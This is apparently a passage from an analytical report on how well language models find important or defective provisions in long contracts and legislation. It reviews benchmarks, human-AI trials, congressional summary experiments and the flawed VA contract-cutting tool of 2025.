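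The third task is the most useful one for an overseer. The model has to quote the faulty passages, explain what is wrong with each and, for legal contradictions, cite the law. The prompt specifies which class of contradiction to look for and defines the five kinds. A quoted passage counts as a match if it shares at least one sentence with the planted defect. When the prompt included a worked example, the models missed fewer defects but also flagged more sound passages. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the explanations from 0 to 5, giving most of them about 4 for clarity and about 2 for completeness. Even the best model cited the right law in fewer than 14% of cases. The models had no way to look up the law, so their citations would probably improve with a search tool.

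CLAUSE therefore shows that four small models from 2024 and 2025 could not do this work with short prompts. Roy Choudhury and colleagues did not test larger models, so the results can't show much about them. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the defects, so they reflect what that model produces when asked for a contract flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both a judge and one of the models tested, though this seems to have made little difference. On CUAD contracts, when the prompt had no example, it scored its own legal citations at 13.7%, and GPT-4o scored the same citations at 12.2%. The benchmark also tests each kind of defect separately, while real problems can interact.

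### Results from 2026

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran ContractNLI, a test with 123 agreements and 2,091 judgments, on current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 83.2% correct, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra (82.6%), Gemini 3.5 Flash (82.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (82.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (81.8%). Always choosing the most common answer would score 46%. The weakest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, scored only nine points below the best and is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, as happened with LaborBench, but Zhang and colleagues did not recheck the key.

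They also asked some of the models the same question about the same agreement twelve times, with small changes in how the prompt presented it. On 93 agreements, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong answer all twelve times in six cases, which made up 42% of its errors. A majority vote over three answers did not improve accuracy, which went from 84.7% to 84.1%. An overseer who asks a model to check its answer again will therefore often get the same mistake. Gun's earlier study of debt covenants found a similar problem with asking several different models.

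For long texts, overseers also need to know whether a model loses accuracy when it sees only selected passages. In *RagHarnessDebugger*, Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system for ContractNLI that can fetch more passages and revise its answer. Their revised system was 1.1 points more accurate than a model reading the whole agreement on one set of contracts and 2.4 points more accurate on another, even though its acceptance rule kept about three-quarters of the available corrections out of the final answer. But the nondisclosure agreements in ContractNLI are usually short, and retrieval has many more chances to miss the relevant clause in a thousand-page bill.

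#### Proofreading: ContractScrub

LegalBench no longer separates models well. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, tested several models for a report on its own model, and almost all of them scored between about 79 and 84 (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8.

*ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much harder benchmark from the same company, tests "scrubbing", the last check of an agreement for mistakes before the parties sign. Experienced lawyers prepared the contracts by hand, with errors such as misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent wording. The score is recall, averaged over the categories of error.

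| Model | LegalBench | ContractScrub | Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 65.4 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8 | 61.7 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 59.6 | 55.5 |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 82.3 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.4 | 51.1 | 80.9 |

The published figures for *ContractScrub* are not fully consistent. The conference abstract reports only one model above 0.60 average recall, while the August 2026 abstract reports one model reaching 0.75. By either figure, the best model missed at least a quarter of the errors. Recall doesn't penalize false alarms, so these scores don't show how many correct passages a lawyer would have to check. Stronger models have come out since.

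The 65% result on ContractScrub is more impressive than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 92% recall on CLAUSE, because ContractScrub gives credit only for finding a particular error, not for a general "yes".

#### Contradictions between distant sections

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions in a software license and development agreement, an investment fund prospectus and two technical specifications. Each contradiction is between sections that are far apart, and neither section is wrong by itself. In the license agreement, for example, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, and another gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about termination.

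Ten models then reviewed the documents in two ways. In one, a single copy read everything. In the other, five copies each read a few sections without knowing about the others, and the system combined their reviews into one report. AI products often divide work like this without telling the user. Every model that could find the contradictions when reading alone lost at least two-thirds of that ability when the work was split.

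The clearest figures come from a repeat of the test on two of the documents, after Fukui discovered that the original instructions had given the readers section labels that did not match the texts. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70 of 80 planted defects (87.5%) when one copy read the whole document and 12 of 80 (15%) when five copies shared it. The 80 are eight defects in ten runs each, so the effective sample is smaller than 80. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each report by comparing it with an answer key.

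Fukui also ran the test on versions without the planted defects. When five copies shared the work, newer Claude models missed fewer contradictions than older ones but raised more false alarms on clean documents. Models from other companies raised almost no false alarms, mostly because they reported few contradictions at all. The combined reports sounded confident in either case, so a reader could not tell from their tone that something was missing.

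This result is relevant to any tool that reads a long text in pieces, including STARA. Reading the whole text at once avoids the problem for a document with a few sections. But models lose accuracy on very long inputs, such as a thousand-page bill, and Fukui's test did not cover that length.

#### Whole legal assignments

A benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, is closer to lawyers' everyday work. It has 1,251 legal matters in 24 practice areas. An AI agent reads the files for a matter and produces a document, such as a memo, which graders check against a list of criteria. *Parthenon Law* (2026) treats such work as acceptable only if every material fact, legal authority, deadline and number survives review. By that standard, the paper's own system is still a draft assistant. Small error rates add up under an all-or-nothing rule. An agent with an independent 90% chance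 of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all 20 about 12% of the time.

An overseer who needs a complete list of dangerous provisions has to apply the all-or-nothing rule, but an agent that meets most of the criteria is already valuable to someone who wants a draft to correct. *Parthenon Law* also compares the agents' time and cost with a lawyer's, but the lawyer's side is an estimate of 3 to 20 hours per matter, because no lawyers have done the benchmark under controlled conditions.

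Current models make few mistakes on plain extraction. In *From Data Room to Report* (2026), a human expert checked 41 details that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini had extracted from German documents for company sales, and all 41 were right. With so small a sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. Across the 2026 results, models are good at reporting what a contract says about a named subject, less reliable at spotting errors nobody has described, and unreliable at finding all such errors.

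### Lawyers working with AI

A benchmark score measures a model working alone, but a legislator or lawyer will use the model as an assistant. No controlled trial appears to have compared lawyers reviewing contracts with and without AI. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), which is often cited on this subject, gave the same contracts to models and to junior lawyers and outsourcing firms working without a model's help. It compared how well and how fast they identified and located legal issues. According to a later paper by the same group, *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), the models were at least as accurate as the people, took less time and cost less.

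The closest thing to a trial of assisted contract review is a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues. Four lawyers who specialize in software and intellectual property checked whether certain uses of datasets complied with the datasets' licenses, a kind of contract. A model trained for the task saved them a lot of time. The study did not measure whether the model changed their accuracy, and four lawyers are too few for general conclusions.

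Larger trials exist for other legal work, and *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reviews them. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave drafting assignments to 59 law students. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster, with little or no change in the quality of their work. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, with different kinds of AI help. Students whose complaints had key passages highlighted finished 30% faster, with no measured loss of quality. Those who got only an AI summary were neither faster nor better.

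*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports a randomized trial. Participants reviewed debt-collection cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who never responded. The AI tool gave its findings with highlighted passages and citations to the file. Participants with the tool were significantly faster and more accurate, which may be the first such result in a study of people and AI working together on a legal task.

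In both trials that used highlighting, the tool led the reader to a passage she could judge for herself. This is a reason to give readers of long bills a list of flagged sections with their text rather than a summary. However, a legal complaint or a debt-collection file is much shorter than a bill, and its reviewer knows what she is looking for.

*ContraVis* (2026) examines how experts check suspected contradictions in contracts. Its software maps related clauses and shows the conflicting ones side by side. The experts accepted or rejected suspected contradictions by comparing the clauses in context. They found the tool useful for inspection but disagreed on whether they would adopt it, and the evaluation found that it should better distinguish contradictions from ordinary legal exceptions. The study covered four contracts and did not measure time or accuracy.

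### Tests of what matters in a contract

Nearly all these benchmarks specify what the model should look for. CUAD supplies 41 questions, ContractNLI supplies 17 statements, and the hardest CLAUSE task supplies a definition of each kind of defect. None of them takes a provision's importance into account in scoring. In ContractEval, missing the name of a contract lowers a model's score as much as missing a clause on unlimited liability.

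Planted defects don't fill this gap, because they are mostly drafting errors. The provisions that have surprised overseers were usually well drafted. The AI clause in the 2025 budget bill contradicted nothing else in it, and J.Crew's lenders lost their trademark collateral through clauses that worked together as written. A model could find every contradiction in CLAUSE and still miss provisions like these.

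A Japanese benchmark comes closer to measuring judgment. The Japan Patent Office and the economy ministry publish twelve model contracts with official commentary on the points that a party should watch. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) turns the commentary into a checklist and counts how many of the points a model raises when it reviews a clause. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, raised 47.8% of them. Its omissions are not necessarily all mistakes, since two competent lawyers would not raise exactly the same points either. But the result does show that a capable model and a panel of experts can notice quite different things in the same clause.

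*XLaw-JP-27B* also trained its own, smaller model for this task. To produce training examples, it took 322 sound clauses from government model contracts and planted in each one of 26 one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party or a right for one party to cut prices. Such terms are lawful and consistent with the rest of the contract, so they resemble the provisions overseers worry about far more than CLAUSE's defects do. But the training did not carry over to the official checklist, where the model raised only 24% of the points. A model can evidently learn to spot planted terms without learning what experts consider worth mentioning, so a high score on planted terms may be weak evidence of how well it reviews contracts in general.

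A model could also work without a list, by looking for terms that are unusual for that kind of contract. In a related study, *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the text. The models were right 88% of the time, experienced lawyers 59%, and people without legal training about half the time. Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual.

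Arbel and Hoffman want to help courts fill gaps in contracts, and did not test contract review. Their figures suggest a way to screen for unusual terms, by hiding each clause in turn, having the model predict it and flagging the clauses it gets wrong. The screen would raise few false alarms on normal terms. But it would flag only about 40% of the unusual ones, because the model would predict the other 60% or so correctly from clues elsewhere in the contract.

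Bills are almost absent from this work. Chen and colleagues do include a test on bills from Congress and California, in which graders compare the model's summary with a reference summary. A summary must cover the bill's main provisions to score well, but a rider on page 278 may appear in neither summary. Contracts are also easier to understand than bills in one respect, because a contract contains most of what a reader needs to understand it. The invented drilling amendment makes no sense without the statute it changes, and no contract benchmark tests whether a model would look up another document. The contracts in these tests also come from parties who were not trying to hide anything from a model, and none contains text aimed at AI reviewers.

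## Asking a model which parts of a bill matter

An overseer reading a long bill usually wants to know which provisions matter before she can say what kind she is looking for. Congressional staff had ways to find these provisions long before language models existed, and a model is worth using only if it improves on them.

### Keyword lists and a Senate rule

*7 Tips on How to Decipher the Omnibus Bill* (Wood, 2014) appeared in December 2014, days before Congress was due to pass a spending bill of more than 1,000 pages. It passes on search advice from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization. The advice is to search for "none of the funds", which introduces a ban on spending money for some purpose, and "by reference", which can bring in another entire bill in a single line. The name of a state or town usually signals money for a local project. Wood also recommends reading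 the bill backwards, because the beginning mostly sets out departments' budgets and the additional provisions come at the end.

The twelve search terms from LegBranch are based on Senate Rule XVI, which forbids the Appropriations Committee to add new legislation to a spending bill. Almost every spending bill the Senate considers contains some anyway. If a senator objects and the presiding officer agrees, the whole bill goes back to the committee, so a senator who finds a violation can use it to bargain with party leaders. "Is amended" marks a change to an existing statute. "Unless" and "determines" often mark a condition on spending. "Or any other" finds bans that also apply to money from "any other Act".

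These terms find text that may break the rule, which is different from text that matters. "Until" flags money that stays available "until expended", a routine phrase, and "Secretary" probably appears on most pages of a bill that funds government departments. The lists also miss alternative wordings. The committee version of the contempt provision in the 2025 budget bill limited spending with the words "use appropriated funds", so a search for "none of the funds" would have missed it. The invented drilling amendment contains none of the terms on either list. If its drafter had used the more common form, "is amended by striking", the LegBranch list would have caught it along with every other amendment in the bill. Still, a keyword search is free and takes seconds, and the overseer can see why it flagged each line.

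Another method that needs no language model looks at how a bill's definitions depend on one another. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) draw each defined term as a point and each reference to another term as an arrow. If the arrows form a circle, the definitions may need only a small clarification, or they may hide a loophole. The researchers found a circle of three definitions in a bill in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. A provision is easiest to bury in budget bills and long bills, but when the researchers compared 1,804 AI bills with one another, they left out about 89 budget bills because these cover so many topics. They also cut the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around their keywords, on average 23% of the text.

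### Software that applies a bill to existing law

The US House has a tool for the problem that makes the drilling amendment hard to spot. Its Comparative Print Suite applies a bill's amendments to current law and shows the result. Committee experts used to do this by hand, and a large bill could take them weeks. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) describes how the software finds phrases such as "is amended", translates each instruction into a formal command, fetches the section of law, and executes the command on a copy. If a bill strikes "President" without adding "each place it appears", and the word occurs more than once, the software issues a warning or an error.

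Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran it on the bills of the 117th Congress, which sat in 2021 and 2022.

| Result | Amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 134,254 | 69.1% |
| Software could not parse the wording | 10,670 | 5.5% |
| Software did not find the law, mostly because the database lacked it | 23,976 | 12.3% |
| The law's text did not match what the amendment expected | 21,905 | 11.3% |
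| Not explained | 3,346 | 1.7% |
| Total | 194,151 | 100% |

At these rates, staff would have to work through about 310 changes themselves in a bill with 1,000 amendments. Some of the mismatches are useful because they reveal typing errors in the bill or conflicts with another amendment. "Completed" means only that the command ran, and Mador-Haim and Hershowitz do not compare the results with prints that people had prepared. The House's Office of the Clerk (2026) has since reported refinements to the language processing but no new accuracy figures.

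Few overseers can use the part of the Suite they need most, which shows how a bill would change current law. All House staff can compare two versions of a bill, but only about 400, who have taken an online course, can see its changes to current law. More than 70 Senate staff have the same access through a pilot, and the public has none. According to the Office of the Clerk, a small number of House staff are also trying out a Text Analysis Program that finds measures with similar text. It could help them find provisions that don't match any earlier bill, like the 6% of spending-bill add-ons that Reynolds and Hanson could not match.

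For the drilling amendment, the Suite would show section 14(c) with the phrase about controlling companies struck out, and a reader who reached that page would see a change to who pays. But the Suite would show a renumbered paragraph in the same form, and it does not sort changes by importance, though a large bill can make thousands of them. A language model could read the Suite's output, which would give the model the old and new law together. No published test appears to have tried this.

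### Official trials of bill summaries

Parliaments have mostly tried AI on a different task, writing summaries. Twelve analysts at the Congressional Research Service write the summaries on Congress.gov, and they can't keep up, so thousands of bills have a late summary or none. In 2024, FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* reported that the agency was working toward five models to help them. The Committee on House Administration (2024) reported that the Library of Congress, the agency's parent body, was also experimenting with AI bill summaries.

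On June 25, 2026, the agency's director, Karen Donfried, reported the results to the House Administration Committee. The agency had tried six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026)). First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, a newsletter article about the hearing, reports that employees reviewed 3,000 summaries, so fewer than 90 passed.

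The result is weaker evidence against current models than it sounds. The agency's written testimony dates the testing to the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, and First Branch Forecast reports that staff used the free versions of popular products. Far stronger models have come out since. The agency has said little about its method, so it is unclear how staff prompted the models or whether they supplied the statutes each bill amends. Without those statutes, a model would struggle to explain how the bill would change the law, which a summary has to do. Outsiders also can't tell how many summaries failed because they left something out, since the agency gave a single pass rate for four standards.

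The agency then divided the work into smaller steps. Donfried told the committee that AI could, for example, identify the bills heading for a vote so analysts write those summaries first (Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*). She also plans to test ChatGPT, Claude and three other products in fiscal 2027. Some congressional offices already use AI. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use it, after an amendment summary from her office reached the Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

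Other official and academic trials provide even less evidence. North Dakota's Legislative Council used Meta's Llama to summarize bills from its past three sessions, and a person checked and edited every summary, but Prairie Public's *ND Legislative Council using AI* (2025) includes no accuracy figures. *LLaMandement* (2024) presents a French model for summarizing legislative proposals and stresses that such models can separate a proposal's substance from its political message. But a neutral summary can still omit the provision a reader needs. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick had ChatGPT and Grok analyze the FoRGED Act, a bill to reform US defense purchasing. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) calls the results promising, citing the models' detailed notes and plain-language summaries.

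### Finding what a summary omits

No published study appears to have measured how often AI summaries of long bills omit consequential provisions. The usual test can't measure this. It uses BillSum, a collection of 22,218 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California with human-written summaries (*A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization*, 2025). Chen and colleagues have Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each new summary against the human one, so a model's score doesn't drop when it omits a rider that the human writer also left out.

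Research on other documents suggests that omissions deserve more attention. Lin and Welch (2026) write in *OmitEHR* that omission is now the most common failure found in evaluations of AI summaries of medical records. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) describes models giving answers that look complete but leave out how long a company keeps data or when it shares data with others. A reader can check a false statement against the source, but Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect.

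Karkehabadi and colleagues check whether a summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source. If a document sets a deadline of 72 hours, for example, their software replaces "72 hours" with other durations, leaves the summary unchanged, and calculates the probability a language model assigns to the summary given each altered source. That probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions the 72 hours and barely move if it doesn't. They tried this on 80 pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair covered a given fact and the other omitted it. Someone has to choose the fact first, so an overseer could use the method to check whether a summary covers a provision she already knows about.

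Lin and Welch get around this by training software on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The software predicts which sentences of a patient's notes a clinician would include, then lists those that look important but are missing from an AI summary. The Congressional Research Service's old summaries could serve the same purpose for bills. Software trained on them would learn what neutral analysts usually mention, so it would help find a bill's main provisions but could not be relied on for kinds of provision they had rarely seen.

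### Ambiguous clauses in Greek laws

Antonakaki and Ioannidis came closer to open-ended review. They took the 20 laws that speakers in the Greek parliament cited most often in 2025 and told Llama 3.3 to list every legal ambiguity in each law and classify each one into one of four categories. The model flagged 312 ambiguities.

| Category | Share of flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terminology | 45% | An authority must take "appropriate measures within a reasonable timeframe" |
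| Executive delegation | 25% | Ministers will set the conditions later, in a joint decision due within six months |
| Circular reference | 18% | A law applies a paragraph as modified by one of its own articles, which amends the paragraph again |
| Contradictory clauses | 12% | Nobody may work more than eight hours a day, but employer and worker may agree on up to five more |

An overseer would certainly want to know about the last example, because the exception cancels the rule for any employer who obtains an agreement.

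The researchers also searched the same laws for 47 vague phrases and 12 phrases that signal delegation to ministers. The search found 214 instances, and its results in those two categories overlapped with the model's by more than 70%. The shares in the table imply that the model flagged about 218 instances in the two categories. The model's advantage was therefore almost entirely in finding circular references and contradictions, which a phrase search is poorly suited to. Antonakaki and Ioannidis are less confident in the model's results in these categories. They expect it to mistake some transitional rules, which only delay a provision's start, for contradictions, and to miss circular references that span two documents. Some of the phrases it flagged as vague are standard legal shorthand.

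No lawyer has yet validated any of the flags. The researchers ran the prompt three times on five of the laws, and each category's share of the flags changed by three percentage points or less, though the model could have flagged different clauses each time. The researchers are arranging for two legal practitioners to judge 50 of the flagged instances, and expect this to give them both precision and recall. It will give them precision, the share of flags that are right, but not recall, because a sample of only flagged clauses leaves out any the model missed.

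Antonakaki and Ioannidis also scored the complexity of all 1,660 items of primary legislation in their 2019 to 2025 archive, with a formula that needs no language model:

*C* = min(10, max(1, 3 + 0.6*h* + 0.04*r*))

Here *h* is the number of hedging phrases, such as "subject to", and *r* is the number of references to other laws. A law with 5 hedges and 50 references scores 8. Twelve hedges are enough for the maximum of 10. The formula uses totals, not rates per page, so long laws score higher because of their length, and a thousand-page omnibus would almost certainly score 10 regardless of its contents. An overseer could use the score to compare short laws, but not to decide where to look in a long one.

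Ambiguity is also only one reason a provision might matter. The AI clause in the 2025 budget bill was fairly clear, and its clarity alarmed its opponents. The Greek laws were in the sample because politicians talked about them a lot, so the sample is a poor place to look for provisions that nobody noticed.

### Reading the budget bill for farmed animals

After the 2025 budget bill became law, someone interested in farmed animals wanted to know how it would affect them but had seen no analysis of this. The bill ran to more than 130,000 words, so this reader wrote a short program that split it into about 50 pieces and sent each to o3, then an advanced OpenAI model, with detailed instructions to look for effects on farmed animals. According to the model's report, the law would strengthen factory farming through larger crop subsidies, better insurance, tax credits for gas made from manure, and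 the weakening of environmental rules that opponents could have used against such farms.

The author published the report with strong warnings that large portions could be wrong, having read it and spot-checked parts of it but not validated it. The author guessed that o3's general analysis could be trusted 80 to 90% of the time and said it was particularly weak on numbers. They advised readers to check the findings before quoting them, not to rely on them for important decisions, and to leave further analysis to experts. The author at first left the findings out of the announcement, fearing that people would take them as fact, and added them only on request.

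The method has a weakness that spot checks are unlikely to reveal. The model read the bill in pieces of about 2,600 words, so it judged each provision without seeing the rest of the bill or, unless the program supplied them, the amended statutes. Fukui found that models lose most of their ability to spot contradictions between distant sections when they read a text in pieces. If one piece creates a subsidy and another limits it, the model could confidently report a wrong finding.

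Yet this was a sensible use of a model. One person with no background in policy work did it, and it covered a subject on which the author had found nothing else. Legislators could have run the same program before the vote. The House received the final text about eight hours in advance, which is enough time to process 50 pieces but hardly enough to verify the output.

### Why importance has no answer key

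To measure how well a model picks out important provisions, researchers need a set of answers they can treat as correct. One workable definition is that a provision is consequential for an overseer if knowing its effect would change what she does. By this definition, the AI clause was consequential for Greene, who said she would have voted no had she known about it, but not for a member who would have voted yes anyway. Each bill therefore needs a separate set of answers for each reader. To produce it, she would have to study every provision, which is the work the tool is meant to spare her. Asking her after a scandal is easier but less reliable, since by then she may have reasons to claim that she would have voted differently.

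Judgments about which provisions matter also change over time. When lenders signed J.Crew's loan agreement in 2014, its reinvestment clause looked routine. The company showed what the clause allowed only after more than two years.

Researchers have therefore used substitute measures of importance, such as newspaper coverage. For *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents*, Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023) collected 13,089 proposals that came before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors over ten years and matched them to articles in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The newspaper had covered about 8% of them, typically one to three of the 50 to 60 proposals at each meeting. The researchers then trained models to predict which proposals it would cover.

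A proposal's text was a poor predictor of whether the newspaper would cover it. A version of GPT-3 trained only on the text reached an F1 score of 0.16, which rose to 0.25 when it also had information about the discussion at the meeting and the public's comments. Proposals that the newspaper covered had taken up 7.7 minutes of discussion on average, compared with 2.1 for the rest. The models did better when expert journalists judged the results directly, identifying the policies the journalists considered newsworthy with an F1 of 0.68.

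News coverage is a misleading standard for judging whether a model can find buried provisions. Journalists told the researchers that city councils sometimes place important policies in parts of the meeting that get little discussion, such as the consent calendar, where members approve many items together. Spangher and colleagues comment that such cases are either rare or get too little attention, and their data can't distinguish the two. Proposals that mentioned a contract, a settlement or bonds were also less likely to get newspaper coverage than those that mentioned housing or cannabis. A model trained on past coverage would learn to rank such items low, even though a contract could easily contain a costly favor, and a test based on that coverage would score the model as correct for ignoring whatever the newspaper had missed.

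Lobbying records are useful because lobbyists read bills closely and are paid to notice what affects their clients. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) trained a model to separate bills that drew lobbying from those that didn't, a task that would be hard even for human experts. But the model labels whole bills, so it can't identify the page that matters, and the records leave out people who had no lobbyist. The drilling amendment might well attract lobbying from drilling companies and none from the county that would pay for the spill.

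### Starting from a stated interest

An overseer can avoid part of this difficulty by asking about something specific she cares about, such as which provisions change who pays to clean up a spill. Unlike the question of which provisions matter, this is a targeted search with an agreed answer, so researchers can measure how well a tool performs it. The animal analysis was also limited to a stated interest, though a broader one.

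The breadth of the interest makes a large difference. A tax credit for manure gas affects animals by making large farms more profitable, and two experts could disagree over whether such an indirect effect counts. Vague criteria are also likely to produce more false alarms. STARA, for example, had a far higher false-alarm rate on unemployment insurance than on federal crimes, which are easier to recognize.

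Overseers can also use a model to check a law against what others have said about it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis chose three promises that ministers had made about each of three Greek laws and asked Llama whether the text kept them. Llama classified two of the nine promises as fulfilled, two as contradicted, and five as left to later ministerial decisions. As with the ambiguity flags, no lawyer has reviewed these verdicts, and the sample is tiny. But a promise gives the model something specific to look for, and a legislator who voted for a law because of a minister's promise has reason to care whether the law keeps it.

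A search of this kind does not cover provisions that the minister never mentioned. An overseer could instead ask the model for every provision that the sponsor's summary of the bill leaves out. Experts could check the answers without agreeing on what is important. For a thousand-page bill the list would be long, since any short summary leaves out most of the text, and she would again have to sort it by her own interests.

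She would still miss effects on people she had not thought of. A model might help by naming who could lose money or a legal right under each provision. For the drilling amendment, a good answer would be the county. To give that answer, the model would need section 14(c) in its input and the information that permit holders can be empty companies.

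## The US Veterans Affairs contract review of 2025

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, and private companies supply much of what these facilities use. In March 2025 an engineer with no background in the subject wrote a program that used a language model to sort VA's contracts by whether the department could do without them. The analysis of the budget bill for farmed animals also came from a program written by one person with no background in the subject, but this time officials received the output, and VA cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts the model had picked out.

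The engineer used the model to look for unnecessary contracts, which is a different task from finding the few important provisions in a long bill. If the model missed the sentence explaining why a hospital needed a service, it was more likely to recommend cancelling the contract.

The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk then ran. He had nearly 15 years' experience in software but no formal training in AI and no experience in health care or government. In February, President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Lavingia started at VA on March 17, finished a first version of the tool with AI help the next day, and spent the rest of the week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them. A source gave his code and the contracts it had flagged to ProPublica (2025),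 a nonprofit newsroom.

### Two passes over the opening pages

The tool ran each contract through an older OpenAI model twice. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for dispensable, and gave a reason.

Lavingia's instructions ranked contracts by their distance from the patient. Level 0 covered "direct patient care", such as bedside nursing, and was safe from cuts. Level 1 included consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that the levels suitable for cutting included diversity programs and anything "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care. The instructions also listed "soft services"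 to cut and jobs that VA staff could easily do, and included a check on whether prices were reasonable.

In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. ProPublica equates this with about 2,500 words, but at six characters per word, including the space, it is closer to 1,700. That is about three to five pages, and the opening pages of these contracts contain only sparse summary information. The same truncation would have removed all seven of the J.Crew provisions, the first of which is on page 21 of the loan agreement. It would have cut off the 2025 budget bill more than 270 pages before the AI clause.

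Truncation is cruder than RAG because it selects text by position alone, so even a very good model has zero recall for anything after the cut. The verdict also looks the same whether the model saw all of a three-page order or the first 2% of a long contract. A few lines of code could have counted the discarded characters and flagged the verdicts based on partial text.

The truncation probably also kept the tool from finding contracts that its own users wanted flagged. Lavingia told the model to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration wanted to end, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information was very unlikely to appear in the first few pages. The model may also have missed some of these contracts because the instructions never defined the term.

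The cut puzzled the experts because OpenAI already had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which VA already had a contract.

### Contracts worth $34 million and contracts worth nothing to the model

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it took an irrelevant number from the page. Public databases such as USASpending had the correct values. Lavingia acknowledged these errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

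Simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts come to $37.4 billion. Earlier that month, VA had valued its roughly 90,000 contracts at just over $67 billion in total, so the tool's figures implied that about 1% of the contracts accounted for more than half of the total value.

Other errors affected the verdicts themselves. One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices, but the model returned "not found" for every detail it was asked to extract. It then flagged the contract as munchable, citing a lack of evidence of direct clinical support and an assumption that the services were administrative. Truncation alone probably doesn't explain the missing details, because a contract number normally appears near the front. The file may have reached the model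 as unreadable text. The model treated missing information as a reason to cancel. A tool with a "cannot tell" option would have sent the contract to a person without a verdict attached.

In other cases the model interpreted the contract correctly but applied a bad criterion. It flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices on the grounds that connectivity is several steps removed from clinical care. It called one contract essential to accurate medical records and billing, then flagged it as a soft service. It also marked a core part of VA's own contract procurement system as munchable. Nearly every justification used some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and in a third of cases the model's reasons included that VA staff could do the work.

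ProPublica showed the code to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, and all of them said it was flawed. But the reporters were looking for mistakes, so their examples don't show what share of the more than 2,000 flags was wrong, and nobody appears to have measured it.

### Which cancellations the tool could have caused

VA began cancelling contracts before Lavingia arrived. Secretary Doug Collins announced a first round of cuts in late February 2025, and VA leaders put the savings at $2 billion. By that Wednesday, according to Federal Times (2025), they had paused the cuts to go through the contracts "line-by-line". On March 3, two weeks before Lavingia's first day, VA announced 585 cancellations. The "munchable" tool played no part in choosing those, although many accounts of it mention nearly 600 cancelled contracts.

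The published counts differ widely.

| Date | Count | Source | Could the tool have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More than 870 contracts to cancel | VA list leaked to Congress and the press | No |
| March 3, 2025 | 585 contracts to cancel | VA | No |
| May 16, 2025 | More than 445 "terminated and closed" | VA list for Congress | To some of them |
| June 2025 | 655 cancelled | Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee | To some of them |
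| July 2025 | 1,667 terminated or being terminated | VA list for Congress | To some of them |
| September 2026 | 435 terminated | VA's Inspector General | To some of them |

VA's spokesman said in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that the May list was shorter than the March announcement because winding down a contract can take months.

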